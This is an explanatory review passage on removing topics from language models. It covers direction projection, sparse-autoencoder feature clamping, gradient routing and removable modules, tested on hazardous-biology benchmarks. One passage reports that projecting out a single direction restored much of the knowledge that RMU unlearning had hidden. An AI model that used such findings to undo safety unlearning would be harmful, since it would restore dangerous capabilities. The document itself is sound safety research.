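Disabling the neurons linked to a whole subject has usually damaged other subjects too. The model may represent chemistry and law separately but in patterns that share neurons, as in the two-neuron example. Or it may not represent them separately at all, in which case targeting something other than neurons would not help. Researchers have tried removing a direction, suppressing features learned by a second network, and training a model from the start to keep a topic in dedicated neurons. The results help distinguish between the two explanations.

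### Removing a direction

To remove chemistry from a layer of two neurons, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Average the activations on chemistry texts and on other texts. Suppose the averages are (2.6, 2.2) and (1, 1).
2. Subtract the second average from the first, which gives (1.6, 1.2), and scale the result to length 1. The chemistry direction is then (0.8, 0.6).
3. Measure how much of this direction a new text contains. For the activations (3, 1), the reading is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.
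4. Subtract 3 times the direction from the activations. This leaves (0.6, −0.8), where the chemistry reading is 0.

This is called projecting out the direction. Readings along directions at right angles to it stay the same. For example, the reading with weights −0.6 and 0.8 is −1 both before and after. Later layers may add chemistry back, so the researcher may have to repeat the procedure in every layer. Zero isn't a neutral value here either, because the chemistry reading averages 1.4 on other texts. Setting it to 1.4 would disturb those texts less.

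In theory, projecting out a topic's direction is far cleaner than silencing neurons. In the earlier calculation with randomly drawn weights, silencing 10% of the neurons removed 44% of chemistry and 10% of law. In a layer of 10,000 such neurons, projecting out the chemistry direction would remove all of chemistry and, on average, 0.01% of law.

Real topics are not independent, however. If *c* is the overlap between two directions, meaning the sum of the products of their weights, then

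share of the other topic removed = *c*²

If the directions for chemistry and biology overlap by 0.7, projecting out chemistry also removes 49% of biology. Projecting out only the part of the chemistry direction at right angles to the biology direction would spare biology, but leave 49% of chemistry. No projection can remove all of chemistry without removing some biology. This limit comes from how the model stores the two subjects, so removing a different kind of unit would not avoid it.

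A single direction can still have a large effect. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) describes work by Arditi and Chughtai on RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU retrains a model to scramble its activations on dangerous text and keep them unchanged on Wikipedia text. Arditi and Chughtai projected out one direction in all layers of an RMU-trained model, which restored a significant fraction of the lost knowledge. So RMU had partly blocked the knowledge rather than erased it. This result is little evidence on whether projection can remove a topic cleanly, since here it restored one.

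### Suppressing learned features

Farrell and colleagues suppressed directions found by a sparse autoencoder and measured the damage to the target topic and elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on a model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's direction by its value and adding the results. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, even if the concept is spread over many neurons. Suppressing a feature changes the activations along its direction, and only on tokens where the feature is active.

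The researchers wanted to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. They targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left 172 for the older model. They measured damage to other knowledge by testing the models on history, geography, computer science and human aging, and they also measured the increase in loss on web text.

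One feature of the older model was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The right answer became less probable only when they set the feature to between −10 and −15. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest value without intervention was 10.88, so −20 was nearly twice as large in the opposite direction. Accuracy on the off-target subjects did not fall even at −30.

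That is a very selective effect, but a model that has lost a piece of knowledge should be unsure of the answer, not certain of a wrong one. With the feature suppressed, the model answered this question wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of its options, about as many as it would by guessing, but across other questions and features the number ranged from 2 to 24. Like counterfactual replacement, suppressing a feature by reversing it can push the model toward a wrong answer without removing anything. Reversing neurons can have a similar effect. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the study of 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, tested the model on what time it would be in a given number of hours. Zeroing the neurons reduced accuracy from 86% to 48%, and flipping their signs reduced it to 17%.

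To remove more of the topic, Farrell and colleagues suppressed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the newer Gemma model. They discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of ordinary text and kept those most active on the dangerous material. At a similar level of forgetting, this hurt performance on unrelated questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. The unrelated questions were also an easy test of side effects, since none covered ordinary biology, medicine or chemistry.

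The features' directions may have mattered in only one of the two models. In one test, the researchers used the biology features only to detect when to intervene, and then pushed the activations along the directions of random features. This worked much less well in the newer model. In the older one it worked about as well as before, so there the biology features may have been useful only for detecting when to intervene, and any kind of disruption may have been enough.

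*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) states a more favourable conclusion in its title than the 2024 results, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses autoencoders trained on contrasts to make the removal more selective. But the 2024 results give no reason to think that replacing neurons with learned features is enough to isolate a subject.

### Steering a topic into chosen neurons

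The third approach controls where the model stores a topic during training. Ordinarily, the model's prediction error passes backwards through the network and adjusts every weight that contributed to it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks the error at chosen points, which depend on the text. On a text about viruses, for instance, the error might adjust only 80 neurons in a layer, though all neurons still take part in the prediction. After training, the researchers delete the neurons chosen for the topic.

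The method doesn't need a label on every relevant text. In one model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, and tokens such as "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas" also became associated with it. The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that neurons which have started to specialise also reduce the error on related text, so other neurons have less left to learn.

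In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table gives the rise in loss compared with the intact model:

| Stage | Virology texts | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After repair, then retraining on two virology examples | 0.182 | 0.032 |

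The deletion alone damaged general text more than virology. Virology became the more damaged of the two only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on web text, so the final ratio of 5.7 reflects both steps. Retraining on web text helps web text most, so part of the difference might also appear after deleting 640 ordinary neurons and retraining in the same way. However, the loss on virology rose by 0.171 even when the 20 routed tokens were left out, so the damage extended beyond those words.

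Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the training so that the model needs no repair. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

- On texts labelled as the target topic, only the reserved parameters change.
- On some texts labelled as other topics, the reserved parameters are set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
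- On all remaining texts, training is normal.

The earlier method blocked the error signal at the neurons' activations, but virology texts could still change the output weights of other neurons. The new method blocks the weight changes directly.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. For comparison, they trained models on Wikipedia without the biology articles (the weak filter) or without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles too (the strict filter). They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

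| Test articles | Masking, then deletion | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general knowledge because the saved computation went into training on it. The masked model lost almost all its biology and very little general knowledge, but the damage to neighbouring fields was considerable. Some of that damage is unavoidable, as the 7% for the weak filter shows, and some may come from losing biology contained in medical articles. Most knockouts of academic subjects would also look better if the off-target tests covered only culture, geography and history.

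A model can do badly on biology just because it has stopped using biological words, a problem that also affects the language knockouts. To guard against this, Shilov and colleagues first trained a correction that raises or lowers the score of each word in the vocabulary, and then measured the loss. The damage to biology remained, and it was hard to undo. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to do as well on the subject as an ordinary model, as many as with the strict filter, while a model treated with RMU needed only 13 million.

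However, only part of the 99% penalty is due to the deletion. Before the reserved parameters were removed, the model was already poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few parameters had been allowed to learn it. With looser masking, the model was much better at biology before the deletion, and the deletion still removed that ability effectively.

Absorption worked well in a smaller test that removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled, the model without its reserved parameters was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

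### Removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four modules of 640 neurons each to the 6,400 neurons in each feed-forward block of an 800-million-parameter model. The modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, a text about virology always updated the virology module but updated the rest of the model only half the time. They also switched on a random module for a fifth of the batches of general text, so that the model would learn to do equally well with and without it.

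Setting a module to zero is the same operation as the other knockouts in this field, but here the result is close to the ideal damage matrix. Gradually turning a module up from zero restored performance on its topic to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged. Performance on virology was also the same whether the other three modules were on or off.

The clearest figures come from a smaller model, trained on children's stories about 48 topics. Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, where 0.61 means that the model does as well as an ordinary model that has completed 61% of its training. With the module for "Alien Encounters" switched on, the ratio was 0.99 for that topic and 0.61 for a topic whose module was off. For filtered models, which had never seen the second topic, it was 0.65. The ratios stay well above zero because predicting a story depends mostly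 on general English. General performance was 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the filtered models, so the separation reduced general performance only slightly.

When only half of the training texts had labels, the average ratio for removed topics was 0.60 with routing in the 800-million-parameter model and 0.85 with filtering, which left the unlabelled texts in the training data. Routing's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal was more thorough in larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to models with up to 32 billion parameters, though to remove unwanted behaviours rather than topics.

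These experiments measured general performance as a single average, which could hide damage to closely related subjects, such as immunology when virology is removed. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap substantially. They measured only the loss and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

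Even so, these results largely rule out neurons themselves as the cause of unselective knockouts. The deleted parts are mostly ordinary feed-forward neurons, and deleting them can be highly selective if training kept the topic there. Ordinary training doesn't keep topics separate, so a biology text changes whichever weights reduce the error, including many that are also used for chemistry. Subject knockouts therefore probably cause general damage because of how ordinary models store subjects, and because the methods of choosing neurons are imperfect. Deleting a unit other than neurons might still help in ordinary models, but no one has yet shown one that isolates a subject as cleanly as routing does.

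### The dispute over neurons as units

Single neurons are also hard to interpret, which is why many researchers had given up on them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet first published in 2024, compared random neurons with random features from a sparse autoencoder. The features were significantly easier to interpret and more specific, while the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. For most features, even the best-matching neuron was almost unrelated to the feature's concept. The comparison was based on when neurons are active, so it doesn't show which abilities depend on them.

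Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are a better basis for tracing how a model reaches an answer than earlier comparisons suggested. They say those comparisons wrongly used the outputs of feed-forward blocks, which mix the contributions of all the neurons together. For subject-verb agreement, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these outputs. When selected by relevance propagation, they were as small as circuits made of learned features.

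The same paper traced how Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It found 257 neurons that contributed substantially and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead. These effects are precise, but the experiments did not measure how the same interventions affect other text.

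Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. They found that many transcoder features read and write almost the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers trained a transcoder again from a different random start. The other features depended much more on the starting point, which makes it doubtful that the model itself uses them.

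In an arithmetic example, removing the contributions of features that matched Llama's addition neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Researchers at Goodfire had also found small groups of neurons that control particular predictions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations. Over their whole range, neurons were clearly harder to interpret, because weaker activations came from several unrelated kinds of text. A knockout silences a neuron at every strength, so it also removes these weaker, mixed activations. Silencing a neuron only when its activation is high might spare other topics, and would be easy to compare with an ordinary knockout.

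Neurons were also poor matches for very specific concepts. When the researchers looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. For the word "red", Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had other meanings, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner match. Learned features may therefore be better for narrow concepts, even if many of them duplicate neurons.

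### From single predictions to topics

Even if 200 neurons are enough for one prediction, a whole topic may need many more. A circuit is sparse when each prediction uses few neurons, regardless of how many predictions each neuron serves. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. If a million different predictions each used 200 of them, the average neuron would take part in about 436 predictions, which could be about chemistry, law and music alike.

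A topic also involves many more predictions than one. If every chemistry question used 100 neurons shared with questions on every subject and 100 of its own, 1,000 chemistry questions would involve 100,100 neurons. Silencing the shared neurons, either alone or with all the others, would harm every subject. Silencing only one question's own 100 neurons would leave the model's answers to the other 999 mostly intact.

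Small circuits would make it possible to disable chemistry selectively if the same neurons appeared in the circuits for many chemistry questions but not in those for other subjects. Chen, Dejl and Toni came closest to testing this in an experiment on Llama-2-7B. Even after they discounted widely shared neurons, the neurons they pooled for different subjects overlapped much more than those for different languages.
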